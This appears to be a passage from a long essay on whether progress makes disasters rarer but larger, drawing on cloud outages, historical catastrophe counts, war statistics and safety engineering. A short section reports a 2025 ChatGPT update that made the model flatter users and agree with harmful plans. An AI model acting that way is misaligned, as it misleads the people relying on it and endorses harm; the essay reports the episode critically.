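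Amazon's failure began in one region, northern Virginia. A delayed automatic process replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another process then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left no addresses. Engineers restored the database in about three hours, but the system that starts new servers relied on it and had built up too large a backlog to recover by itself. Amazon's other regions kept running, although some services elsewhere depended on Virginia. Customers who had paid to keep copies in two regions could often carry on.

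Customers may not know which providers they depend on. When Google Cloud failed in June, some of Cloudflare's services failed as well, because Cloudflare stored important data with an outside supplier that relied on Google Cloud. A company that used both providers to protect itself against outages could have lost service from both on the same day.

#### Were scattered servers more reliable?

Small organisations' own servers also break, usually without making the news. Few public records of these failures exist, so they are hard to compare fairly with failures at large providers. In 2008 Google cited research by the Radicati Group, which found that companies running their own email had 30 to 60 minutes of unplanned downtime a month, plus time for maintenance. Google put its own figure at 10 to 15 minutes. The comparison is old, and Google was selling hosted email, but it is plausible that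 large providers have less downtime because they can afford spare machines and engineers who work through the night.

At the Radicati rate, a company would lose 6 to 12 hours a year. An Amazon customer who was down for all 15 hours of the October 2025 outage lost more than that. Such an outage is unusual, though, and many customers recovered sooner. Averaged over several years, customers of the large providers probably lose fewer hours.

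Organisations that run their own computers instead of using the cloud can also suffer large failures. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon took more than 600 public services offline and destroyed many civil servants' files, which had no backup. The government ran the data centre itself, but it had concentrated its computers as a cloud provider would, with less protection than a good provider offers.

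Computing therefore fits the pattern of rarer but larger failures better than railways do. The harm so far has mostly been lost time and money, and nearly everyone recovered within days. The harm would be much more serious if a cloud failure lasted for weeks, or if it stopped engineers from restarting a power grid that the cloud needed.

#### Shared errors in AI models

A few AI models now serve hundreds of millions of people, so one flaw can reach all of them at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans. The fault affected conversations around the world, while a bad human adviser normally misleads only their own clients. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and the correction reached everyone quickly, which would have been impossible with millions of separate advisers.

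Using models from different companies gives less protection against errors than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Someone who trusted any answer that two models agreed on would therefore accept a wrong answer on most of the questions both got wrong. With four options, random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement may have little to do with how companies build their models. But larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

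## Have the worst disasters grown over the centuries?

Records from one industry can't settle whether overall risk has risen, because the decline of an old danger such as smallpox might outweigh a growing one in computing or power supply. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, therefore counted the worst disasters of every kind. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), he found 11 events since 1500 that each lasted less than ten years and killed at least 1% of the world's population.

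The dated list below comes from Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*. He took death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each by the world's population when the event began. He left out technological disasters because they had killed far fewer people. Even the highest estimate for the Banqiao dam failure, 240,000 deaths, is about 0.006% of the world's population at the time.

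| Event | Years | Deaths (millions) | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–20 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic in Mexico | 1545–48 | 9 | 1.7% |
| Deccan famine, India | 1630–32 | 7 | 1.4% |
| Bengal famine | 1769–73 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–84 | 11 | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–93 | 11 | 1.2% |
| Famines in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–79 | 17 | 1.2% |
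| Famines in east-central China | 1907–11 | 22 | 1.3% |
| First World War | 1914–18 | 20 | 1.1% |
| Influenza | 1918–20 | 41 | 2.2% |
| Second World War | 1939–45 | 70 | 3.1% |

Many of these totals are rough, and small changes to them would alter the list. For example, some historians put the Chinese famine of 1959–61 well above 30 million deaths, which would add it to the list as a twelfth event. The list also depends on the ten-year limit, which excludes the Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–64).

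Eleven events in a little over 500 years is a base rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt also found that an event ten times as deadly was roughly a tenth as likely, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 1. If that pattern holds, the chance of an event that kills at least 10% of humanity is 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. This is an extrapolation, because none of the eleven came close to 10%. The only two events in his full list that did were the Plague of Justinian in the 540s, which killed about 15% of humanity, and the Black Death, which killed about 27%.

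The worst disasters, as a share of humanity, happened long before the steam engine. The record since 1500 is less reassuring. The two deadliest events in the table both happened in the twentieth century, though there would be an 11% chance of that even if size had nothing to do with date. Four of the eleven events began between 1907 and 1939, and none has begun since. If the chance of such an event were a steady 2% a year, there would be about a 20% chance of none between 1945 and 2026, so this calm could easily be luck.

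Steinhardt looked at a larger set of events, those that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, and found no trend between 1500 and 1900. The number of events rose between 1850 and 1950, which he suspects is because people kept better records, and fell sharply afterwards. The first half of the twentieth century had nine famines of this size and five major wars, while the second half had one of each.

### Did technology cause any of the eleven?

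Steinhardt infers that the mere presence of technology can't push the risk far above the base rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe of this size. He also considers whether the number of catastrophes might track economic growth instead of time. The world economy has doubled about as many times since 1900 as in the previous 1,900 years, so on that assumption there should now be far more catastrophes per decade than in the past, but he sees no sign of this.

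But technology helped cause or enlarge several of the eleven. Ocean-going ships brought smallpox to Mexico. Railways carried grain away from hungry districts in the famine of the 1870s, and later supplied the mass armies of the First World War. Troopships and crowded camps spread influenza at the end of that war. The Second World War would have killed far fewer people without bombers, tanks and states that could organise whole economies for war. The Chinese famine of 1959–61, the possible twelfth event, followed a government campaign to industrialise quickly.

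Steinhardt's inference is therefore too strong if it means that technology had no part in these events. He acknowledges that most catastrophes have several causes, and he thinks some technologies are dangerous because they resemble the old causes. Engineered germs can copy themselves, as natural ones do, and nuclear weapons raise the worst-case damage from war. He also expects AI to raise the chance of a 10% catastrophe over 25 years from 5% to 15%.

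The count is better evidence about total risk. Technology made some wars and epidemics worse, but it also made famine much rarer, and six of the eleven events were famines. Together, these effects have not visibly raised the rate. This is evidence against the conclusion of the winding spring argument, which is about risk from all causes. It is weaker evidence about the premises, because none of the eleven events began as a fault in a useful machine or network.

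### Man-made disasters in the twentieth century

Steinhardt leaves open whether technological disasters too small to meet his threshold are increasing. Les Coleman examined this in *Frequency of Man-Made Disasters in the 20th Century* (2006), using databases of disasters in industrialised countries. He found "an exponential growth" in their frequency. *Uses of Energy Psychology Following Catastrophic Events*, a review of trauma treatments, repeats that phrase as evidence that the world is getting worse.

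Even if this growth is real, it means that disasters became more common, whereas under the winding spring argument they should become rarer and larger. Disasters could also have increased exponentially just because industry and travel grew. A country with ten times as many factories, each as safe as before, will have ten times as many factory disasters.

Better reporting could produce the same curve. A mine explosion that killed 12 people in 1910 might appear only in a local newspaper, while a similar one in 1990 would probably enter an international database. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* describes this problem in EM-DAT, the most widely used disaster database. The research centre that runs it began compiling data only in 1973 and set up EM-DAT in 1988. The number of recorded disasters rose steeply in the same years, as satellites and computers made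 it easier to learn about distant events.

*Geospatial and Temporal Patterns of Natural and Man-made (Technological) Disasters (1900-2024)* (2024) found a dramatic increase in both natural and technological disasters in EM-DAT. Recorded earthquakes and eruptions also increased, and industry causes hardly any of those, so much of the increase must come from better records or from more people living in hazardous areas.

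Counting only disasters above a certain size can reduce the bias, because people are more likely to have noticed large ones in any decade. Resources for the Future's *Recent trends in major natural disasters and industrial accidents* describes a database limited to natural disasters that killed at least 25 people and industrial accidents that killed at least five. But an accident that killed five people could easily have gone unrecorded in the early twentieth century, so a threshold that low would not remove much of the bias from a long record.

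Another way is to study rich countries in recent decades, where few deadly accidents go unrecorded. *Privatization and Multi-Fatality Disasters* counts technical disasters that killed ten or more people in Britain, Germany, France and Italy. Their combined rate rose from 3.0 a year in 1970–78 to 4.5 in 1979–97, then stayed about the same, at 4.4, in 1998–2007. The countries differed greatly. Britain's rate fell from 1.4 a year to 0.4 between the last two periods, while Italy's rose from 1.1 to 1.5.

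The closest match to "larger failures" is in *Are Disasters Really Getting Worse?* (1994), by the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz. He found that the chemical industry doubled in size during the 1970s while accidents that killed five or more people happened just as often, so the risk per unit of output roughly halved. In the 1980s the frequency again stayed the same, but there were more major incidents and more people died. That decade included Bhopal, and one event can dominate a short record, as with air crashes in 2025.

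### Is war declining?

War caused the deadliest event since 1500, so it matters greatly to total catastrophic risk. It is mostly deliberate, so the mechanism in the winding spring argument doesn't cover it, but researchers have studied its statistics more thoroughly than those of any other kind of catastrophe.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence has declined, including war between states. He credited stronger governments, trade, democracy and literacy, among other things. Great powers have not fought each other directly on the scale of the world wars since 1945, and historians call this period the "long peace". Annual battle deaths fell by more than 90% between the late 1940s and about 2010, according to *News*, a roundup of research on peace and human rights.

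Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reply that seventy years is far too short to show that the danger has fallen. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The distribution of death tolls had such a heavy tail that the average toll would be infinite if nothing capped the size of a war.

To account for the cap on deaths, Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale so that the world's whole population corresponded to infinity. If H is the world's population, a war that kills y people gets the value −H × ln(1 − y/H), leaving aside a small correction for the minimum size. With 7.2 billion people, a war that kills 70 million gets a value of about 70.3 million, so the transformation hardly changes the figures for wars that have happened. A war that killed 99% of humanity would get a value of about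 33 billion. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the stretched values and then converted the result back into deaths. The resulting average was finite but at least one and a half times the average in the record, because it allowed for wars larger than any yet seen.

Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the timing of large wars over the last 500 years. The gaps between these wars looked like those between random events that are equally likely every year. The result hardly changed when they varied doubtful death tolls or removed part of the data. This matters because the figures for early wars are so poor. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, may have killed 13 million people or a tenth as many.

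#### How long would peace have to last?

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses a shorter but much better record, which covers battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The sizes of the largest 51 wars fit a power law with a tail exponent of about 0.53, so a war ten times as deadly is about 30% as likely. This tail is even heavier than the one for epidemics.

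Clauset called a war "large" if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Such wars began on average once every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939, and every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the date of every war and gave each one a size drawn at random from the whole record. He repeated this many times, producing histories in which the chance that a war would be large never changed. A stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940 appeared in 62% of them.

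He then extended the simulated histories into the future, assuming that large wars kept occurring at the lower postwar rate. The peace would have to last about 100 years beyond 2003 before fewer than 5% of the unchanging histories looked as calm. With no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. At least one has already occurred, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to battle deaths far above the threshold.

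A decline in the very worst wars would take even longer to detect. If a kind of event happens once every T years on average, the chance of none in t years is e^(−t/T), which falls below 5% when t is about three times T. In Clauset's model, a war as deadly as the Second World War happens about once every 161 years, so it would take about 480 years without one to show, at the usual 5% level, that the rate had fallen.

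In Nautilus' *Here’s Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile*, Clauset explains that his finding is compatible with Pinker's main claim. The number of wars of each size has stayed about the same while the population has grown, so a person is less likely to die in a war than in the past. He also accepts that alliances, trade and democracy reduce the risk of war between particular countries, but any effect on the total number of wars was too small to detect.

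The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a gloomier conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019), finding no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate. According to *Can a war cause human extinction?*, his estimates imply that any given war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War. If a new war began about every two years, as in Clauset's data, the chance of at least one such war in a century would be about 23%.

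The same estimates give a 3 in 10,000 chance that a war causes at least eight billion battle deaths. That would require nearly everyone on Earth to die as a soldier, which shows how unrealistic a fitted curve's estimates can be beyond the range of the data. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* describes analyses that fitted 111 types of distribution to past wars and gave astronomically low chances of extinction. Estimates for the most extreme wars therefore depend mainly on which curve the researcher chooses.

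#### Is "no trend" the right starting point?

*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies that found a change in the pattern of wars around 1950 or 1965, some of them using a wider range of wars than Clauset did. But the same studies sometimes find other possible breaks, in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. The more dates researchers try, the more likely they are to find one that seems significant.

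Critics of Cirillo and Taleb have a good point about the burden of proof, since failing to reject "no change" is not evidence that nothing changed. Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* objects that Cirillo and Taleb assume one unchanging process produced everything from trench warfare to suicide attacks. Only new data on extreme wars could overturn that assumption, and those data accumulate very slowly. The economist Michael Spagat, who defends the idea of a decline, concedes that the world may simply have had 70 years of good luck.

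Victorian optimists made the mistake that Cirillo and Taleb warn about. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of prediction methods, quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining. His evidence included nearly forty years of peace before the Crimean War, but the First World War began in 1914.

Neither side finds that wars have grown, which is the most relevant result for the winding spring argument. Clauset thinks this stability is remarkable, given how much weapons, states and populations changed in 200 years, and he has no explanation for it. But war sizes have a heavy tail, which makes both increases and decreases hard to detect. If the chance of an enormous war had doubled in 1945, the record might look the same.

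### Limits of the historical record

The same is true of catastrophes in general. Suppose the yearly chance of an event that kills 10% of humanity rose fivefold in 1945, from Steinhardt's 0.2% to 1%. The chance of no such event by 2026 would still be 44%, compared with 85% if the risk hadn't changed. Eighty-one years without one are only weak evidence against a fivefold increase. The record is better evidence about smaller catastrophes. If the yearly chance of an event that kills 1% of humanity had doubled from 2% to 4%, the chance of none since 1945 would be only 4%.

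The answer also depends on whether disasters are measured by number of deaths or by the share of humanity killed. Killing 1% of humanity would have taken about five million deaths in 1520 and would take more than 80 million today. The five events in the table with the most deaths all began after 1875, but there is no such clear pattern when events are ranked by share.

Cirillo and Taleb object to measuring war deaths as a share of world population because this inflates old conflicts and makes violence seem to decline. They quote the psychologist Robert Epstein, who asked whether Pinker would be satisfied with two million war deaths a year once the population reached nine billion. Clauset adds that dividing by world population assumes that a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. These are good reasons to use death counts when studying how much harm wars do or how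 they spread. Shares are still the better measure of how close humanity has come to a loss it could not recover from.

Population growth also puts more people at risk. Clauset's model gives a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths. Such a war was impossible before about 1800, because fewer than a billion people were alive.

Finally, no one would be left to record a human extinction. If a thousand worlds each had a 50% chance per century of losing all their people, about one would still have historians after ten centuries. Those historians would find no extinctions in their records and might conclude that their world was safe, though it had been in extreme danger throughout. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

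This problem is less serious for disasters that leave most people alive, because survivors can record them. Other species also provide a partial check on estimates of natural risk, since people would probably be here to study a mammal's extinction whether or not it happened. Steinhardt cites fossil evidence that species last about a million years on average. But fossils can't be used to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons or laboratories, which have existed for only a tiny part of that time.

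### Better outcomes, worse possibilities

Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe* (2020), by Adam Salisbury, argues that writers like Pinker judge progress by what happened and ignore what could easily have happened. Salisbury accepts that people became healthier, richer and better educated, but he thinks the range of possible outcomes widened at the same time. A war in 1962 could have threatened all of humanity, whereas the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century could not plausibly have done so, because nobody had the weapons.

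Much of his case concerns weapons, which the winding spring argument leaves out. But the distinction between what has happened and what could happen also applies to large ships that have never sunk.

One attempt to test the idea with data, *Variance of the annual conflict and epidemic/pandemic deaths*, examines whether yearly deaths have become more erratic. War deaths as a share of population fell by about 24% a century along the fitted trend, and their variance over ten-year periods hardly changed. This doesn't refute Salisbury, because the variance reflects only deaths that occurred, not the risk of a nuclear war that hasn't happened.

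Physical facts are better evidence about how bad the worst outcome could be. Engineers can work out how much water a dam holds, and governments can count warheads, without waiting for a disaster. On this evidence, Salisbury is clearly right that the worst possible outcome of a war has become worse. Estimating how likely that outcome is requires other evidence, and near misses are an obvious candidate.

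In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, the disaster modeller Gordon Woo (2021) points out that actuaries treat past losses as fixed, although events could have gone differently. His method is to ask what small changes would have turned a past near miss into a disaster. This can yield far more information than studying disasters alone. For example, counting only disasters at American chemical plants would have missed the 17 releases that could have been as bad as Bhopal.

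But it is hard to know how close each near miss came to disaster. If 17 similar releases all end harmlessly, the chance of disaster from each one could still be as high as 16%, because at that rate all 17 would end harmlessly about 5% of the time. For American reactors, researchers could add up the danger from near misses because they knew which safety systems still worked and how often those systems fail. Nobody has such figures for decisions made in a crisis.

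Salisbury's main example is a crisis of this kind. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and its captain wanted to use a nuclear weapon. In Salisbury's account, three officers had to consent. Two agreed, and the third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Salisbury says the target was Florida, but the weapon was a torpedo meant for ships. The story also depends heavily on one crew member's later recollection, and it is unclear whether firing the torpedo would have led to a full nuclear war.

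The requirement for three officers to agree was a safeguard, and it worked. An optimist can take the incident as evidence that several things must go wrong before a catastrophe, while a pessimist can point out that two of the three officers had already agreed. If there were five such incidents during the Cold War, each with a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one would do so was about 5%. With a 10% chance each, it was 41%.

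The number of near misses is also hard to compare over time. Governments often keep such incidents secret for decades, so recent years can look safer than they were. Industries that encourage staff to report mistakes can have the opposite bias, because the count can rise while the work becomes safer.

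## Can safety and resilience keep pace with scale?

The main objection to the winding spring argument is that progress also makes countries rich enough to protect themselves. A rich country has more to lose in a disaster, but it can afford inspectors, sea walls and hospitals, and it can rebuild after a loss that would cripple a poor one.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1980), in *Richer is Safer*, observed that nearly every increase in industry and wealth between 1870 and 1970 came with an increase in safety from accidents and disease. On the economics site Econlib, he and Adam Wildavsky called the better health of people in rich countries "a rule without exception". But these averages mostly reflect illness and everyday accidents, so they are weak evidence about very large disasters.

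Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), also compared two strategies for achieving safety. Under anticipation, a central authority predicts dangers and tries to prevent them. Under resilience, people try things, suffer failures, learn from them and recover. He thought resilience was usually better, because nobody can predict most dangers, and money spent on the wrong one can't be spent on the right one. He described the many small experiments of a free society as "interrogating the unknown", a phrase quoted in Reason's review of the book, *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*.

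Wildavsky's theory is partly an argument against concentration, because trial and error works well when errors are small and frequent, and concentration makes them large and rare. He accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, so the question is how many modern failures should be handled that way.

### How much protection is worth buying?

The researcher Carl Shulman has made an economic version of the objection. The costliest earthquakes and hurricanes tend to be recent, because there is now more for them to destroy. But some protection costs about the same however rich the world is, so it becomes better value as the economy grows. Suppose an asteroid has a one in a million chance each year of destroying a year's worth of world output. If output is $100 trillion, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and a $200 million-a-year programme to deflect the asteroid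 would not pay for itself. Once the economy has grown fourfold, the same programme prevents an expected loss of $400 million a year, twice its cost.

Most protection isn't all-or-nothing like this, and the amount worth buying then usually grows more slowly than the amount at stake. Suppose a warehouse holds $100 million of goods, and its yearly chance of burning down is 1% divided by the number of units of fire protection, which cost $10,000 a year each. The owner minimizes the combined cost of fires and protection by buying 10 units, which reduces the yearly chance of a fire to 0.1%. If the warehouse expands to hold $400 million of goods, the best number rises only to 20 units. Fires are then half as likely but four times as large, so the expected loss doubles from $100,000 to $200,000 a year, although it halves as a share of the goods' value.

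A sensible owner can therefore face rarer but worse disasters and a higher expected loss, even as each dollar of goods becomes safer. Protection must also become cheaper to meet the break-even rule in this example. If the price of a unit falls to $2,500 as the warehouse expands, the owner buys 40 units. Fires then become a quarter as frequent, which exactly offsets their larger size.

Shulman doubts that his argument works as well for man-made dangers, which he considers more probable than natural ones. Technological progress makes it easier to create nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or harmful AI systems, whereas economic growth doesn't make asteroids larger. Restricting a dangerous technology also costs more as the industry around it becomes more valuable, so protection may become more expensive as fast as the economy grows.

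### Has wealth made weather disasters less deadly?

In *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, Formetta and Feyen (2019) used the insurer Munich Re's records of 16,412 floods, storms, droughts, heatwaves and cold spells between 1980 and 2016. They drew a circle around the centre of each event and estimated how many people lived inside it and how much economic output they produced. They then divided deaths by the number of people exposed to get a death rate, and damage by the output exposed to get a loss rate.

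Between 1980–89 and 2007–16, the death rate fell about 6.5-fold and the loss rate nearly fivefold. The improvement was fastest in the early years and in poorer countries. But at the end of the period, the death rate in poorer countries was still 4.4 times that in richer ones, and about nine times for coastal floods and windstorms.

These results support the objection, but they mostly describe typical disasters. For each year, Formetta and Feyen used the median rate for each kind of event, which hardly reflects the largest ones. Total recorded deaths showed no significant trend, even though the world's population grew by only about half between the two periods. Better reporting may explain part of this, because adding many small floods to the records lowers the median even if no fewer people die. A few enormous disasters also affect the total. The heatwaves in Europe in 2003 and Russia in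 2010 account for 15% of all the deaths in the data, and neither happened in a poor region.

Over a longer period, total deaths from weather disasters did fall. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* cites a World Meteorological Organization finding that they fell almost threefold between 1970 and 2019. That comparison depends partly on one event, a cyclone in 1970 that killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. But Bangladesh is also good evidence that protection can work against the worst storms. In 2007, another powerful cyclone killed about 3,400 people there. The country was still poor, so its warnings and storm shelters probably mattered more than its wealth.

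Many people remain badly protected. *One-fifth of the world's population at high risk from climate-related hazards* (Hill, Gorgulu and colleagues, 2025) bases the estimate in its title on both where extreme weather strikes and how vulnerable households there are.

Weather is also a relatively easy test for the objection. A port's growth does not make hurricanes stronger, so its defences only need to protect more people and buildings. A chemical plant is a harder test because, as it grows, it also holds more of the chemical that can escape.

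### How do industries make accidents rare?

Regulators expect each critical system on an airliner to fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could prove this by testing, since a single test system would have to run for about 114,000 years. Engineers therefore calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts and their backups, which they usually assume fail independently.

Real parts are seldom so independent. *When Failure is an Option*, by the sociologist John Downer (2009), opens with a British Airways jumbo jet that lost all four engines after flying into volcanic ash on 24 June 1982. The crew restarted them and landed. Four engines gave little protection because the same ash stopped them all.

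Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that airliners are as reliable as the calculations predict, but mainly because of experience rather than the calculations. Manufacturers have kept roughly the same basic design for almost seventy years, and airlines have flown it an enormous number of times. Investigators study each crash, and engineers correct the detail that failed. For example, two Comet jets broke up in 1954 after cracks that pressure tests had failed to predict started at the corners of openings in the cabin, and later airliners have rounded windows.

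Such lessons are often very specific, so they remain useful only if the next aircraft resembles the last one. Manufacturers put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both promised large fuel savings. Safety also becomes harder to improve as accidents become rarer. Downer points out in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that each tenfold improvement requires engineers to allow for conditions that are ten times rarer.

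Good organisation can also prevent accidents. In 1984 the Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including air traffic control, an electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Researchers now call these "high-reliability organisations". *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) found that carriers performed very well even though their crews were young and about half the officers left each year.

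People in such organisations train constantly, check one another's work and treat small errors as signs of larger problems. They follow the usual chain of command in routine work, but in an emergency the person who knows most can take charge, whatever their rank. They also encourage people to admit mistakes. In one case, a sailor reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Aircraft had to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and the sailor received a public commendation.

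Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Better organisation can explain only part of that fall, because the Navy had many more aircraft in 1954, and later carriers and jets had safer designs. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so their work doesn't show how often organisations with similar habits suffer disasters. Carrier crews handle many landings a day, so they get far more practice than operators get with a once-a-century failure.

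### Do extra safeguards make things safer?

Perrow objected that backups make a system more complicated and so create new ways for it to fail. According to a summary of *Normal Accidents*, safety devices started an alarming number of accidents. At Chernobyl, the operators were testing a safety arrangement when the reactor exploded.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare Perrow's theory with the Berkeley researchers' more hopeful one. Serious accidents may be very rare under either theory, so we can't tell which is right from the absence of an accidental nuclear war. Sagan therefore searched military archives for near misses.

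One false alarm happened during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

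Another was the 1968 crash of a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs near Thule, Greenland. The bomber was watching the base's early-warning radar so that, if contact with the radar was lost, commanders would know whether an attack or a technical fault was to blame. If the bomber had crashed onto the base and destroyed the radar, commanders could have mistaken the accident for an attack. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air the next day.

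Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He argues persuasively that safeguards can create unplanned dangers, but his cases do not show that safeguards make accidents more likely overall. The bombs at Thule did not produce a nuclear explosion. Some of the danger came from the demand to keep weapons ready for immediate use. According to an official history from 1986, quoted by the National Security Archive, keeping weapons assembled and deployed prevented the government from taking every possible step to make them safe.

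Sagan later applied the same reasoning to guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Extra guards can backfire if one of them is a traitor, if guards leave the work to one another, or if managers take more risks because they feel protected. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, a force of 10 has about a 1% chance of including at least one, and a force of 100 has almost a 10% chance.

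Ghaffarzadegan's (2008) simulation in *How a System Backfires* supported two of these three hypotheses, but it is only a model. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn sensibly replies that Sagan's argument is a reason to think carefully about how many guards to hire, but doesn't show that hiring more would bring no benefit.

Perrow's theory is hard to test. He called the Y2K problem, in which old software might misread the year 2000, the "quintessential 'Normal Accident'" of the time, but very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* points out that this could mean either computer systems were less interdependent than people feared or the preparations had worked.

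### Can other industries copy aviation?

Downer thinks aviation's success does not transfer to technologies with few units and varied designs. He cites Concorde, whose supersonic speed required unusual wings, materials and landing gear. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years. One crashed near Paris in 2000, killing 113 people. Downer infers that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

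One crash is weak evidence for that. If Concorde's true rate had been one crash in 500,000 flights, there would still have been about a 10% chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights. But this uncertainty supports his main point, because Concorde's perfect record before the crash proved very little about its safety.

Safety is much harder to demonstrate for nuclear reactors than for airlines. As with great wars, showing that accidents are no more frequent than a given rate requires an accident-free record about three times as long as the average gap between accidents at that rate. Airlines could therefore demonstrate a rate of one crash in ten million flights with 30 million safe flights, which is less than a year's traffic. Showing that a reactor melts down no more than once in 100,000 years of operation would take 300,000 years of operation without a meltdown, which the world's 400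 or so reactors would need about 750 years to accumulate.

Reactors also differ widely in design and location. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how different those plants were from others. Downer replies that if one plant's accident is no evidence about the safety of other plants, its years without an accident are no evidence either.

Near misses partly make up for the lack of accident data, and those at American reactors suggest that safety has improved a lot. But analysts need the same kind of models that Downer distrusts to estimate how close each one came to a meltdown. His argument is therefore a better reason to think that nobody can know a reactor's exact risk than to think that the risk is high.

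This also exposes a weakness in relying on safety to offset scale. An industry that replaces a hundred plants with one gains a hundredth as much operating experience each year, but needs that plant to be a hundred times safer.

Even a good safety record can deteriorate. Nobody died when a panel blew out of a new Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024, but it happened because someone had failed to reinstall the panel's bolts. Downer worried because aviation's safety depends on expensive habits that regulators cannot fully enforce. A company can neglect these habits for years before accidents reveal it.

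Planning for a major accident makes sense when its probability is uncertain. Downer notes that American officials studied the consequences of a reactor disaster in 1957, but after 1975 they largely treated such disasters as too improbable to consider, so evacuation plans dealt mainly with small leaks.

### Are large failures a price of efficiency or a choice of design?

Engineers can often limit how far a failure spreads while keeping most of the benefits of scale, as they did by using smaller cargo tanks in oil tankers. The size of the drawbacks depends on the system.

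**Compartments** keep a failure in one part from spreading to the rest. Perrow favoured building systems from modules, partly because engineers can test each one separately. Walls inside a ship take up space and slow loading, so car ferries often have long, open vehicle decks. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, with its bow doors open. Water spread freely across the vehicle deck, and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people.

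Perrow applied the same idea to finance. American law separated ordinary banks from investment banks in the 1930s, and Congress let them combine again in 1999. He thought letting them combine helped the 2008 crisis spread. He may be right, but Lehman Brothers, whose collapse set off the worst of the panic, was an investment bank that had never merged with an ordinary one.

**Circuit breakers** disconnect part of a system when something goes wrong. They interrupt service, sometimes for a false alarm, and they can make a failure worse if many act at once, as happened when generators disconnected in Spain in 2025. People may also react to them in advance. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if prices fell by 7%. Investors rushed to sell before prices hit the limit, the markets closed early twice in four days, and regulators abandoned the rule.

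**Reserves** give people time to repair damage. A large spare transformer for a power grid can cost millions of dollars and sit idle for decades, but without one a city could wait more than a year for a replacement. People may also use up a reserve, such as spare grid capacity, in normal times.

**Diverse suppliers** reduce the chance of losing everything at once. If a factory has one supplier with a 5% chance of failing each year, it loses its whole supply about once in 20 years. With two such suppliers that fail independently, it loses everything about once in 400 years, but loses part of its supply about once in 10 years. It must also inspect two sets of parts and give up some bulk discounts. And the two suppliers may still share a source, as the infant formula brands did.

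### Should we break up dangerous concentrations?

In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow expected organisations and regulators to keep failing, so he wanted to reduce the harm their failures could do. According to a review in *American Scientist* (2008), he blamed America's vulnerability on concentrations of hazardous energy (such as dams and toxic chemicals), of people living close to such hazards, and of economic and political power.

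One of Perrow's main examples was chlorine, which travels through American cities in 90-ton railway tank cars. He wrote that a release could endanger up to seven million people, though a gas cloud drifts with the wind and would reach only some of those living nearby. He proposed smaller shipments and routes that avoided large cities. He also wanted fewer people living on floodplains and less dependence on Microsoft Windows.

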